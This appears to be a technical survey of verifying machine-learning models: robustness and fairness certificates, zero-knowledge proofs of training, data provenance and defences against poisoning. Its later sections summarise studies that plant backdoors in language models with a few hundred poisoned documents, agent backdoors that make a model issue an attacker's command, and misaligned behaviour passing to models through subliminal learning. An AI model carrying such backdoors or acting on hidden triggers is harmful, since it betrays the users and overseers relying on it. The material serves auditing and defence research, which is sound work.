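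The title refers to a class of problems for which nobody knows a method that is fast in every case, and most computer scientists believe none exists. An expanded version, *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022), shows that the problem remains NP-hard even with one layer and one output. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) gives a short argument that restricting the hidden layers to ReLU does not make the problem easier, because two ReLU neurons can replace a neuron that passes on any value z, using the identity z = ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z).

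These are worst-case results, so some large networks may still be easy to check, but they matter for cryptography as well as running time. One similar person who received a different decision is enough to show that a model is unfair to a customer, and anyone can check that evidence quickly, whereas a proof of fairness has to rule out every such person. If NP and coNP differ, as is widely believed in complexity theory, some networks are fair around a customer but have no short proof of it. Zero-knowledge techniques do not remove this limit, because they only hide evidence the prover already has. Scalable systems therefore prove a stronger condition that is easier to check, and they fail to certify some fair models.

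### Looser bounds for larger networks

PANDA, the system in *Certified but Private*, takes this approach to prove local robustness to changes of up to ε in each feature. It uses an algorithm called CROWN instead of searching the regions one by one. CROWN replaces each neuron with two straight lines, one above its true output and one below.

For example, suppose a ReLU neuron's input z can be anything from −1 to 3. Its output is never below z and never above 0.75(z + 1). Once every neuron is bounded by two such lines, the network's output lies between two linear functions, whose largest and smallest values are easy to compute. CROWN works through the network layer by layer, using the limits for earlier layers to draw the lines for later ones. The decision cannot change if no other decision can score higher than the original.

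The provider chooses the lines outside the proof and then proves only that they are valid. For the upper line on a ReLU neuron, checking the two ends of the range is enough. For smooth S-shaped functions, Zhong and colleagues show that it is enough to check the two ends of the range and the two points where the curve has the same slope as the line.

The computation grows polynomially with the number of neurons. For digit-recognition networks with 2.9 million parameters, proving took 3.8 to 5.6 minutes on one processor core, depending on the type of neuron, and checking took 10 to 14 seconds. These networks are about 10,000 times larger than FairProof's. However, the prototype leaves out the step that hides the weights, which Zhong and colleagues estimate would increase the proving time by only a small constant factor.

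The faster calculation gives looser bounds. For example, a network that computes ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) always outputs 0. For x between −1 and 1, the upper line for the first neuron is 0.5(x + 1) and the lower line for the second can be x. Subtracting gives an upper bound of 0.5 − 0.5x, which reaches 1 at x = −1. The bound is loose because the calculation doesn't account for the two neurons always canceling out, and this looseness can build up over many layers.

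This matters more for some models than others. On the digit networks, CROWN certified at least 93 of the images tested for each model. On other tasks, with 100 tests each, it certified 54 for a classifier of medical questions, 18 for a lunar lander and only 3 for a detector of bot-written text. PANDA then produced proofs for all the certified cases. When CROWN fails to certify a case, the auditor can't tell whether the model is fragile or the bound is too loose.

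The evidence on fairness is much more limited, since the experiments include only one fairness test, on FairProof's network with hidden layers of 8 and 2 neurons. PANDA proved the result in 35 seconds, and FairProof took 66. To give a customer a fairness certificate this way, the provider could make one proof for each combination of sensitive values, each proving the same decision.

Rounding leaves another gap, because PANDA proves only that rounded versions of CROWN's calculations pass its checks. Zhong and colleagues have not proved that a network that passes is robust, even in its rounded form. They mention a concurrent system, Azkaban, that accounts rigorously for rounding errors but has slower and larger proofs.

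PANDA also requires the auditor to know the input. *Privacy-Preserving Robustness Verification for Neural Networks* (Song, Luan and colleagues, 2026) uses secure two-party computation to keep both the customer's data and the model private, and runs in 0.1 to 200 seconds. But its method assumes that both sides follow the protocol, so it is poorly suited to auditing a dishonest provider.

### Bounds on the gap between groups

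A certificate for one customer cannot show whether the model approves one group more often than another. *FairZK* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with a bound that combines the weights with two numbers for each feature i. The first, δᵢ, is the difference between the two groups' averages. The second, Δᵢ, is the largest distance between anyone's value and their own group's average.

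Take a logistic regression, which computes a linear score and converts it to an output between 0 and 1 using an S-shaped function, the sigmoid. The two groups' average scores differ by |Σwᵢδᵢ|. Nobody's score is further than Σ|wᵢ|Δᵢ from their group's average. The slope of the sigmoid never exceeds 1/4, so the difference between the two groups' average outputs is at most

> ¼ · |Σwᵢδᵢ| + ½ · Σ|wᵢ|Δᵢ.

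Unlike the limit on w₃, this formula accounts for the postcode. In the example above, the postcode has a weight of −3, the group averages differ by 0.8, and Δ is 0.9. The bound is 0.6 + 1.35 = 1.95, while the true difference in average outputs is 0.49. Two averages of numbers between 0 and 1 can never differ by more than 1, so the auditor learns nothing from a bound of 1.95.

The same happened in every experiment that Zhang and colleagues report. Their bounds ranged from 1.17 to 11.74 for logistic regressions and from about 10 to over 2,000 for neural networks, although none of the measured parity gaps exceeded 0.25. They acknowledge this and suggest using the bound as a score for comparing models with the same architecture, with public models as reference points. Within each set of three models they compared, models with lower scores had smaller gaps. However, the difference in scores was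 a poor guide to the difference in gaps. Two networks trained on census data had scores of 57.0 and 54.8, but gaps of 0.095 and 0.007.

A dishonest provider can also lower its bound without changing any decision. If the insurer divides all its weights by 100, every claim's score keeps its sign, so the insurer approves the same claims as before. The bound falls from 1.95 to about 0.02, but the gap in approval rates is still 0.8. The formula limits only the difference in average outputs, which Zhang and colleagues treat as the parity gap. That difference equals the gap in approval rates if the insurer approves each claim at random with a probability equal to the output, but not if it approves every claim above a cutoff. An auditor of a model with a cutoff should therefore not accept a low bound as evidence of similar approval rates.

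For neural networks, FairZK computes the bound layer by layer, using the spectral norm ‖W‖ of each weight matrix W, the largest factor by which the matrix can lengthen a vector. If the groups' average inputs to a layer differ by a vector of length r, that length is at most ‖W‖r after multiplication by W. A second term accounts for the spread within each group. The calculation assumes the worst case at every layer, which helps explain scores in the thousands.

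Computing a spectral norm inside a proof would be slow. The norm is the square root of the largest eigenvalue of WWᵀ. The provider therefore computes the eigenvalues with ordinary software and proves only that they are correct. For a matrix W with rows (3, 0) and (0, 1), the eigenvalues of WWᵀ are 9 and 1, and the norm is 3. A provider that wanted a smaller bound might list the eigenvalue 1 twice and leave out the 9. The proof prevents this by requiring the matching eigenvectors to be perpendicular, within a small allowance for rounding. For a square matrix with F rows, the work inside the proof grows with F² instead of F³.

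FairZK needed 343 seconds on one core of a MacBook Air to produce a proof for a network with 47 million parameters. OATH, which proves the model's answers on thousands of individual cases, would need an estimated 115 days for a network of similar size. But Zhang and colleagues trained the 47-million-parameter network, on a dataset of about 45,000 people, only to test FairZK's speed, and they do not report the network's fairness score.

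The auditor also has to trust the facts about the inputs. Zhang and colleagues suggest taking them from census statistics, or from a third party that holds a private dataset and proves that it calculated them correctly. Such a proof does not show that the records are genuine or that they resemble the insurer's customers. The maximum distances are especially unreliable. A sample gives a reasonable estimate of an average, but the next customer may be more extreme than anyone in the sample, and the bound would not apply to them. A single faulty record, like the one in the mortgage audit, would make the bound enormous.

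### Free text

No comparable bound exists for the free text of a large language model. FairProof and FairZK work with fully connected networks that turn a fixed list of numbers into a decision. FairZK needs the average of each input feature in each group, and a prompt has no fixed list of features. FairProof needs a measure of distance between people, but a small change to a prompt can completely change the right answer.

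The length and meaning of the output also make fairness hard to prove. A provider might be able to bound the probability of a single next word, but a letter contains hundreds of words. Even a tight bound on every word would not establish whether two letters treat their readers equally well, because that depends on what the letters mean. A chatbot's auditor therefore still has to collect answers and judge them.

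## Proving how a model was trained and on what data

An auditor can also ask how a model came about. In full, the statement behind a proof of training covers the starting weights θ₀ and the random choices r as well as the committed data S and the committed model h:

> h = Train(S, θ₀, r).

Garg, Policharla and colleagues defined such proofs in 2023. In their version, the auditor receives the proof, fingerprints of the model and the data, and a specification of the training procedure, including the number of steps, the architecture, the learning rate and the batch size. A lender accused of neglecting fairness safeguards could use such a proof to show that it followed them, and a company accused of copying a rival's model could use one to show that it trained its own.

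### One training step as a proof

Developers train most neural networks by gradient descent. The training program runs the model on a few records, measures the error, calculates how each weight contributed to it, and adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the error.

The insurer's two-weight model can learn in the same way. Suppose experts give claim A a target score of 1 and claim B a target score of −1. The starting weights are 0.50 and −0.20, and the learning rate, which sets the size of each move, is 0.1. Claim A has features 3 and 1, so the first step is:

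1. Compute the score: 0.50 × 3 − 0.20 × 1 = 1.3.
2. Compute the error: 1.3 − 1 = 0.3.
3. Multiply the error by each feature to get the gradient: 0.9 and 0.3.
4. Subtract a tenth of the gradient from the weights, which become 0.41 and −0.23.

Each line is an equation between hidden numbers, so the provider can turn it into constraints, as it does when it runs a model on a test case. In a neural network, the error has to travel back through every layer. If a layer multiplies its inputs X by its weights W, and G is the gradient from the layer above, then the gradient for W is XᵀG, and the layer below receives GWᵀ. Sumcheck handles matrix products like these well, but a full training step needs about three matrix products for each one in a prediction.

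Rounding needs more care in training than in prediction. If the insurer's weights have two decimal places, the next step, on claim B, should change them by 0.049 and 0.196. Rounding to the nearest hundredth gives 0.05 and 0.20, and the weights become 0.36 and −0.43. Earlier proof systems simply cut off the extra digits. An update of 0.009 would then vanish every time, and the model could stop learning. Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues (2024), in *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models*, prove proper rounding with one equation and some range checks. To show that b is a/c rounded to the nearest whole number, for positive numbers, the provider proves that

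> 2a + c = 2cb + r, with 0 ≤ r < 2c.

Here r is the remainder. For the update of 0.049, a is 49, c is 10, b is 5 and r is 8. Proper rounding improved accuracy by up to 11 per cent in the experiments.

To cover a whole run, the provider commits to the weights after every step. The proof for step t shows that the weights with fingerprint cₜ, together with the batch for that step, produce the weights with fingerprint cₜ₊₁. Each proof starts from the weights that the previous one ended with, so the provider cannot replace the weights halfway through without being detected.

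Some systems fold thousands of proofs into one so that the auditor doesn't have to check each separately. Suppose each step has a leftover value that is zero only if the provider carried out the step correctly. Instead of proving that e₁ and e₂ are both zero, the provider commits to them, receives a random number z and proves that e₁ + z·e₂ is zero. If either leftover is wrong, at most one value of z makes the sum zero. The provider then folds each remaining step into the result until the end of the run. Real constraints also multiply hidden numbers together, so practical folding schemes include a correction term for the extra products. The auditor receives the first fingerprint, the last fingerprint and a single proof.

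### Starting weights, data order and luck

A proof of training is almost worthless if the provider can choose the starting weights. Suppose the insurer wants the weights 0.1 and −0.9, which make its model deny claims A, B and C. It can start training from those weights and set each claim's target to the score the model already gives it. Every error is then zero, so training changes nothing, and the insurer can give a valid proof that the training procedure produced its model.

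The order of the training data also affects the model. With the same data, starting weights and learning rate, training on claim A and then claim B gives the insurer's model weights of 0.36 and −0.43, while the reverse order gives 0.49 and −0.46. A new claim with features 1 and 1 scores −0.07 under the first pair of weights and 0.03 under the second, so the insurer denies it under the first and approves it under the second. A provider who controls the order could try thousands of orders and keep the model it likes best. It could do the same with any other random choice, such as which neurons to switch off during a step. Control over the randomness can even be enough to plant a backdoor.

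Waiwitlikhit and colleagues' system, ZkAudit, deals with this by making the provider fix the data before the training order. The provider commits to every record, sorts the commitments and publishes them, and only then uses a public source of random numbers to set the order. The starting weights are either random or those of a public model. If no public source of random numbers is available, the provider and the auditor can generate the numbers together with a coin-tossing protocol, as they do in AudiFair to generate test data.

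A provider who dislikes the draw can still abandon the run, add a harmless record to the data, and publish new commitments to get another draw. The auditor should therefore keep a register of commitments and limit restarts.

A proof of fine-tuning, which means further training of an existing model, doesn't cover the earlier run that produced the starting weights. If someone trained the original model on stolen records or planted a backdoor in it, even a perfect proof of the fine-tuning will not reveal this.

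### What these proofs cost

Garg, Policharla and colleagues built their first system for logistic regression, one of the simplest models in use. On a dataset of 262,144 records with 1,024 features each, ordinary training took about 1 second. Proving took about 70 minutes, with 518 seconds for the training and 3,690 seconds for checks on the data, excluding a preparatory phase that they did not time. The provider can reuse the data checks if it trains another model on the same records.

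Garg and colleagues combined two kinds of proof. For rounding and similar operations, the provider simulates several parties who compute the result together from random-looking shares of the data, and commits to what each party saw. The auditor then asks to see what a random selection of the parties saw and checks that their accounts agree. These proofs are quick to make but very long, so the team used short algebraic proofs for the additions and multiplications. The provider can also read the data in pieces, whereas an earlier attempt with a standard proof system ran out of memory on 2,000 records.

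Proofs of training for neural networks followed in 2024. ZkAudit proved training steps for image classifiers and small recommendation models, with audits costing as little as $108 and $10 respectively. Its proving time roughly doubles with each extra binary digit of precision. Kaizen, by Abbaszadeh, Pappas, Katz and Papadopoulos, changed how the proofs for many steps combine, which Allen and colleagues call essential for getting beyond toy examples. But according to *zkLLMPoT*, Kaizen needs about 15 minutes per step for VGG-11, an older image-recognition network. At that speed, 10,000 steps would take more than three months. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) cites a much faster recent result, a system that proves an update in less than a second for a model with 10 million parameters.

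*ZKBoost* presents a proof of training for XGBoost, which builds decision trees by repeatedly choosing the question that best separates the remaining records. The proof has to cover these choices as well as the arithmetic, since a provider could otherwise choose a worse question that suited its interests.

The most detailed evidence for language models comes from *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a system later renamed VeriLoRA. It produces proofs of fine-tuning with LoRA, a method that freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, a typical addition has about 65,000 numbers, compared with about 17 million in the matrix itself. The times in the table are so long because the proof still has to cover the data's path forward through all the frozen layers and the error's path back.

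| System | Model | Reported proving time |
|---|---|---|
| Garg, Policharla and colleagues | Logistic regression | 70 minutes for the whole run |
| ZkAudit (Waiwitlikhit and colleagues) | Image classifier | 48 to 328 seconds per image, depending on precision |
| Kaizen | VGG-11 | About 15 minutes per step |
| zkLoRA (Liao and colleagues) | Language models with 3 to 13 billion parameters | 122 to 249 seconds per step, plus 156 to 554 seconds for commitments |

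Each zkLoRA step used a single training example. If every step needs both the proof and the commitments, proving a fine-tuning run on 10,000 examples would take one graphics processor about 32 days for the smallest model and 93 days for the slowest one. A provider with many processors could finish sooner by proving different steps at the same time, since all the intermediate weights are known once training is over.

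Xia and colleagues, whose team includes one of zkLoRA's designers, say the published proving times are about a thousand times as long as an ordinary training step, but they measured higher ratios themselves. For a 7-billion-parameter model, proving a step took 5,000 times as long as the ordinary step with 64 tokens of text and 11,100 times as long with 2,048 tokens. For a 13-billion-parameter model with 2,048 tokens, a step took 327 seconds and needed more memory than a 40-gigabyte graphics processor has.

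Nobody has proved the pre-training of a frontier model, the long first phase in which it learns from trillions of tokens. If proving takes a thousand times as much computation as training, proving a three-month run on the same computers would take about 250 years. A 2026 research agenda by Xia and colleagues proposes that the provider instead commit to the state of the computation in real time and prove parts of it later. Special network hardware would monitor the data passing between machines, so that the provider could not record one run and carry out another. The agenda lists building devices that can keep up with this traffic as an open problem.

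A smaller experiment suggests the recording is feasible, at least for fine-tuning. In a system that Xia and colleagues cite, the provider commits to intermediate values during fine-tuning, and trusted hardware later repeats a random sample of the work. This slowed training by 11 to 36 per cent. For a 14-billion-parameter model, it also required storing 179 to 304 gigabytes of data for every 2,048 examples. Xia and colleagues suggest replacing the trusted hardware with zero-knowledge proofs of the sampled steps, but they leave open how often the provider would have to prove a step to deter cheating.

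### Statements about the training data

The provider can combine a proof of training with a statement about the committed records. The simplest statement is that a particular record is among them. The provider can build a Merkle tree by hashing every record, then repeatedly hashing the results in pairs until one value is left. That value can serve as the commitment to the data. To show that a record is in the tree, the provider reveals the hashes beside its path to the top. For a million records, that is only 20 hashes, and a zero-knowledge proof can hide even those.

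To prove that a record is absent, the provider can list the records' hashes in increasing order. If the hashes are 12, 31, 58 and 77, the provider can show that 31 and 58 are neighbours. A record whose hash is 40 would lie between them, so it isn't there. The auditor also needs a proof that the whole list is in order. The method finds only exact copies, because changing one pixel of a picture gives it a completely different hash.

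ZkAudit is much more flexible. The auditor can choose any function F of the data and the weights, and the provider proves its output. For instance, a photographer could ask whether any training image is within a set distance of one of theirs. The proof guarantees that F ran on the same records and weights as the training proof, but F may still be a poor test of copying. Running F on every record also adds computation.

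A provider can also prove that it filtered its data:

> S = Filter(S_raw) and h = Train(S, θ₀, r).

This rules out skipping the filter or putting a rejected record back in. The auditor still has to assume that S_raw is what the provider collected and that the filter removes the right records.

Claims about the licences and sources of training data need outside evidence. Akgül, Borg and colleagues (2025), in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, have the provider commit to a manifest that lists the sources, their licences, the preprocessing and a quota for each category of data. A proved sampling procedure then draws every batch from this manifest, either in public or without revealing which records it picked. An auditor could confirm, for example, that at most 10 per cent of the examples came from a certain source. Akgül and colleagues report no quota violations, 17 to 31 seconds of proving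 per step, and a final certificate that takes less than 0.2 seconds to check. Xia and colleagues point out that the paper does not report the model's size, so these times are hard to compare with zkLoRA's.

The weak point is the manifest, because if the provider labels a pirated book as public domain, every proof about licences will still be valid. Honest mistakes are also likely. Akgül and colleagues cite research that found missing or ambiguous licence information in many widely used datasets.

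In *ZKPROV* (Namazi, Nemecek and Ayday, 2025), an authority such as a hospital signs a description of its dataset that includes a fingerprint of the records. The provider fine-tunes a model on these records, and when a doctor asks the model a question, the answer comes with a proof that links the model to the signed dataset. The proof takes about 1.5 seconds on a MacBook Air for a model with 32 layers. This is much faster than the other systems because the provider doesn't prove the training.

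The provider proves that the hospital's signature on the dataset description is valid and that it correctly subtracted the original weights from the new ones. It then combines this difference with numbers derived from its commitments to the signed description, which is supposed to tie the model to the dataset. But none of these checks involves a training step. A provider could take the hospital's signed description, train its model on text from the internet, and do the same calculations with the resulting weights. Under the protocol as published, the checks would pass. The proof also includes a hash of the question and the answer but doesn't show that the model produced the answer. Namazi and colleagues say that the model could not have reached its state without exposure to the claimed data. Their formal proof of soundness doesn't support this, because a proof counts as forged there only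 if the authority never signed the description.

*Verifiable Data Provenance in Machine Learning Training* (Sharma, 2026) presents a method for proving how linear and logistic regression models were trained. The thesis considers a bank that suspects another company of training a model on stolen customer records. The bank commits to its own records in advance, and the company commits to its training data and proves each training step. An auditor can then check whether each training record belongs to the bank's set without seeing the records. Proving a step with 256 records and 23 features took about 3 seconds, and each membership check took 4.5 milliseconds.

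Sharma's protocol also has a gap between its training proof and its membership check. The proof uses a commitment to the columns of the data table, while the check uses commitments to its rows. Sharma assumes that both contain the same data and acknowledges that the protocol does not enforce this. A dishonest company could therefore train on stolen records and have the auditor check legitimate ones. In the thesis, Sharma calls closing this gap the most important next step.

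### Why absence is harder to prove than presence

Showing that a model did not learn from a record is harder than showing that it did, because the provider has to account for everything that ever influenced the weights, rather than point to one training step that used the record.

The weights alone cannot prove which data a model was trained on. In the insurer's first training step, claim A moved the weights from 0.50 and −0.20 to 0.41 and −0.23. A different claim, with features 6 and 2 and a target score of 2.45, would have produced the same weights. Its predicted score is 2.6 and its error is 0.15, so its gradient is again 0.9 and 0.3. If the insurer had no right to use claim A, it could record the other claim instead, and anyone who repeated the step would get the same weights.

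Thudi and colleagues made this point about real models in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2022), which examines companies' claims to have removed a person's data from a model. Different datasets can produce the same or nearly the same weights, so a plausible training record without the person's data doesn't show that the company never used it. Forgery is easier when the auditor repeats the training on ordinary hardware and accepts small differences, because a forged step then only has to match approximately.

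A proof of training makes this kind of forgery much harder. It checks exact whole-number arithmetic, so a near match fails. And if the provider must commit to its data before learning the starting weights and the training order, it cannot work backwards from a finished model. It would have to find innocent records that lead to the desired weights without knowing the order in which they will be used.

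Proving that a record was not in the committed data does not prove that the model learned nothing from it. The provider could have trained on a paraphrase of the record, started from weights that somebody else trained on it, or used text written by another model trained on it. To rule these out, an auditor has to require more proofs, for example of how the original model was trained, and will usually reach an earlier model or dataset that lacks the necessary documentation.

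Testing the finished model for traces of its training data is a poor substitute for a proof of training. With *zkLLMPoT*, a provider can prove its model's loss on a single text, and a very low loss suggests that the model has memorised that text. But a model may predict a famous sentence well because it has seen many quotations of it, and it may have learned from a text without memorising it. Akgül and colleagues cite research showing that such tests cannot reliably show whether a particular record was in the training data. They conclude that providers should commit to their data beforehand.

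### Cheaper evidence

Some researchers have given up cryptographic certainty to make checks practical for large models. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023), use the fact that a model temporarily becomes unusually good at predicting text it has just been trained on. The provider gives the auditor its data, its code and copies of the model saved during training. The auditor checks that each copy is especially good at predicting the data that the provider says was used just before that copy was saved. The auditor has to run the model but doesn't have to repeat the training. Unlike with a zero-knowledge proof, the auditor must be allowed to see the data.

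Liu and Sharma point out that the method is poor at detecting additions, because the declared data can leave all the expected traces even if the provider secretly mixed in other data. This is a serious weakness, since additions are the main concern for anyone worried about poisoning.

Their own system records a small fingerprint of the weights at every step, along with hashes of the batch and of the optimizer's internal state. The records form a signed chain, and the system repeats a random selection of the steps to check the recorded results. For a language model with 2 billion parameters, the system made training at most 19 per cent slower and used at most 11 per cent more memory. By comparison, zkLoRA is thousands of times slower than training.

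The number of false steps makes a big difference to the chance of detection. If the system repeats each step with probability p, the chance that it misses k false steps is

> (1 − p)ᵏ.

With p at 1 per cent, 500 false steps would all go undetected with a probability of 0.7 per cent, but 10 would all go undetected about 90 per cent of the time. The fingerprints are meant to make small, targeted changes to the weights harder to hide, so the system doesn't rely on repetition alone. But an auditor worried about brief tampering needs a much higher p, which requires more checking.

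The fast version of the system also depends on an assumption that cryptographers would find uncomfortable. A program on the provider's own machine signs the records. Liu and Sharma have disguised the program's code and assume that the provider cannot extract its keys or imitate it. A version built on zero-knowledge proofs would avoid this assumption but would be slower. The fast version seems adequate for the research leaderboard they have built, but a company with a billion-dollar model and a regulator to satisfy would have a stronger motive to break it.

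Here too, proving that a record was not used in training is harder than proving that it was. An auditor with only the final weights can use the system to check that a given record was used. To check that a record was not used, the auditor also needs access to the training data.

### When the records are not what the proof assumes

A proof of training starts from a table of numbers, so it cannot show that the claims in the table happened, that the labels are right, or that the customers in it resemble those the model will be used on. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues state that ZkAudit does not protect against data poisoning.

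A certificate can also fail because of something as simple as a repeated record. Luck and colleagues show this for differential privacy, which limits how much a trained model can reveal about any one record. A training procedure is ε-differentially private if, for any two datasets S and S′ that differ in one record, and any set E of possible models,

> Pr[Train(S) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε · Pr[Train(S′) ∈ E].

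With ε = 1, including a record can make any outcome at most 2.7 times as likely. (Practical versions also allow a small probability that the limit fails.)

The standard way to train a model with differential privacy is to shorten any record's gradient that exceeds a fixed length, then add random noise in proportion to that limit. A provider can prove in zero knowledge that it did this at every step, but *zkLLMPoT* reports that proving it takes about 100 hours, even for a standard set of small images.

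In Luck and colleagues' attack, the provider copies the records whose privacy it wants to weaken and adds the copies to the data before training. Each copy obeys the limit on its gradient, but ten copies together can have ten times the influence of one, and the noise is still only large enough to hide one. By the usual rule for groups of records, the guarantee for the person whose record was copied weakens from ε = 1 to ε = 10, and the factor of 2.7 becomes about 22,000. The provider does not need to see any audit data in advance. It also doesn't break the proof system, because it does run the private training procedure on the committed data. The certificate correctly states the guarantee for each record, but the customer needed one that covers all of a person's records together.

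The auditor could require a proof that no two records are identical. This is easy to prove if the hashes are sorted, because the proof only has to show that each hash is larger than the one before. The provider could still get past this check by changing one unimportant digit in each copy. A stronger rule would allow only one record per customer number, but then the auditor would need someone trustworthy to issue the numbers.

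## Whether checking the training data can rule out poisoning

A proof of training is just as valid for poisoned records as for clean ones. To guard against false claims planted among the insurer's committed records, the auditor could ask who supplied the records, have the insurer filter them, require a training method that limits how much a few records can affect the model, or test the finished model.

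### Signed records

Signatures address the problem of a provider who makes up its own data. Luck and colleagues suggest that the provider could prove that trusted, independent parties generated the training records. In the insurer's case, repair shops could sign their invoices, and the insurer could prove in zero knowledge that every invoice in the committed set has a valid signature. The insurer could then no longer invent invoices, and an outsider could not submit one in a shop's name without the shop's secret key.

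Models need signatures too, since many developers start from a model that somebody else trained. In *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem*, Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues (2025) adapted Sigstore, a signing service for open-source software, to sign models. The publisher logs in with an existing account, such as one from Google or Microsoft, and receives a certificate that ties a temporary key to that account for about ten minutes. The publisher uses this key to sign a hash of the model, and the signature is added to a public log that nobody can delete entries from. Users can then check that they have the version the publisher signed, and the publisher can watch the log for signatures it did not make.

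Signing takes about 1.5 seconds for a model with 8 billion parameters and 32 minutes for one with 405 billion, and nearly all of the 32 minutes goes into hashing the files. But few publishers sign their models. Hugging Face, a popular site for sharing models, has its own signing feature, and Meiklejohn and colleagues cite research that found it in use for fewer than 2 per cent of the site's models.

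A signature doesn't show what a model does or how its publisher made it. Signed data can likewise be false. A dishonest repair shop can sign a false invoice, and a thief can sign one with a stolen key. Such theft is a realistic worry. Researchers found 1,681 leaked Hugging Face access tokens, some of which could have let an attacker upload a model under someone else's name.

Signatures are weaker still for text from the web, because a website's owner often doesn't write everything on it. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) estimates that a comment planted on a web page by an attacker has a 0.13 per cent chance of ending up in a language model's training data. It also finds that such comments do not seem to make the usual quality filters reject the page. A reputable site could therefore honestly sign a page that contains an attacker's text.

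Signatures are more useful after someone discovers a bad source, because the provider can then look up which records came from that source and which models it trained on them.

### Filters

A provider can also prove that it filtered its records. *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (2026) gives a working proof of this kind for federated learning, in which many participants train on their own data and send only their weight changes to a server. The server compares the directions of the changes, leaves out those inconsistent with the others, and averages the rest. It then proves that it made every comparison correctly, applied the threshold for leaving changes out, and averaged the right ones. In tests against several poisoning attacks, the filtered models lost little accuracy.

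But a poisoned change that points in roughly the usual direction passes the threshold, and the server's proof is still valid. Researchers sometimes fail to distinguish running a filter from removing all the poison. Sun and Zhang (2023) write in *PoT* that a model owner can prove its training data "free from poisoning attacks". Their protocol would prove only that the owner correctly ran certain statistical tests and cleaning methods. Their experiments cover only proofs that a record is or is not in the training set.

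For large language models, a filter would have to be extremely good, because a very small number of documents can be enough to plant a backdoor. The main evidence comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. The researchers trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They put 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions in each model's training data, meant to make the model write gibberish after a certain phrase. Larger models received more clean data, at about 20 tokens per parameter, and some of the smaller models received half or double that amount. The researchers trained each combination of settings three times with different random choices.

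They then had each model continue 300 pieces of text, with and without the phrase, and measured how random the continuations were. One hundred documents did not reliably plant the backdoor in any model, but 250 did so at all four sizes, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter models, the 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the training tokens.

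In these experiments, the attack's success depended on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the data. Earlier research had assumed that an attacker needs a fixed share, which would make the largest training sets the hardest to poison. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they fine-tuned existing models, where raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

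This makes filtering hard. If the largest models' 260 billion training tokens came in documents of 1,000 tokens each, there were 260 million documents. A filter that wrongly flags one clean document in 1,000 would flag 260,000 of them, far too many to check by hand to find 250 poisoned ones. The provider could delete everything the filter flags, but if it catches 90 per cent of poisoned documents, an attacker who plants 2,500 will still get 250 through.

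The study is limited because gibberish is easy to plant and does little harm, and because Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoor survives the later training that turns a raw model into a product. Anthropic says in its summary of the study that the pattern may not hold for larger models or more harmful behaviour.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, trained models on poisoned data and then used only clean data to turn them into agents that run commands on a computer. The backdoor, which made the agent issue a command chosen by the attacker, survived the clean training. With 0.1 per cent of the original data poisoned and a trigger that can occur in ordinary requests, the 4-billion-parameter model issued the command at least once in 32 attempts for 92.7 per cent of test requests. Smaller models were less vulnerable, with figures of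 51.9 per cent at 1.7 billion parameters and 13.1 per cent at 0.6 billion.

However, 0.1 per cent of the data was about 500,000 documents. In a single training run with 2,500 documents and a rarer trigger, the largest model issued the command for only 1.4 per cent of requests. *SilentCall* (2026), a study of fine-tuning, also found that the number of poisoned examples matters rather than their share, but in 161 training runs no backdoor took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when these made up 49 per cent of the data. The number an attacker needs evidently depends on the behaviour and the type of training, so an auditor cannot treat 250 or any other number as a general safety limit.

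### Harmless-looking data

A filter for harmful content fails when training on harmless content does damage. Cloud and colleagues showed in 2025 that this can happen and called it subliminal learning. In their experiment, described in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), they told a teacher model that it was obsessed with cats, had it continue sequences of numbers, and trained a student model on those numbers. The student sometimes began to name cats as its favourite animal, although the data contained no mention of cats. The effect was reliable with OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, and it also appeared in Qwen2.5-7B, an open model. The researchers also found that misaligned behaviour can pass from teacher to student in this way.

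Their explanation assumes that both models start from the same weights. The teacher's numbers depend slightly on every part of its weights, so training the student to produce the same numbers moves the student's weights toward the teacher's. If the models start from different weights, there is no reason to expect the same adjustments to have the same effect, and Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between such models.

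Later studies disagree about when subliminal learning occurs. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to LoRA, which trains only a small addition to the weights. But Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, reproduced it without LoRA in a model with 160 million parameters. They also found transfer between models with different starting weights, different training data and different architectures, although it was usually much weaker. When teacher and student were copies of the same small model, 97 per cent of students developed a stronger preference for the chosen animal than any student in the comparison group, and the median increase among them was 35 percentage points. When the models had different starting weights and had seen their training data in a different order, the figures were 19 per cent and 0.8 percentage points.

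Ordinary prose can also pass a preference to a model trained on it. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) reports that this happened with faithful paraphrases in which a keyword search could find no trace of the preference. It happened even when the meaning of the text went against the preference.

An insurer could prove that none of its training records mentions a certain repair shop and still have a model that favours the shop. This could happen by accident if the insurer used another model to write practice claims for training, and that model already favoured the shop. The auditor could ask for proof of which model wrote the data, but would then face the same problem of checking that model for unwanted preferences.

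### Partition and vote

Some training methods limit the effect that a small number of records can have, so the poisoned ones don't need to be found. Levine and Feizi (2020) proposed a simple one in *Deep Partition Aggregation*. The provider splits its records into, say, 250 parts and trains a separate sub-model on each. A fixed rule assigns each record to a part based only on that record's contents, so an attacker cannot move other people's records by adding new ones. The 250 sub-models then vote on each claim.

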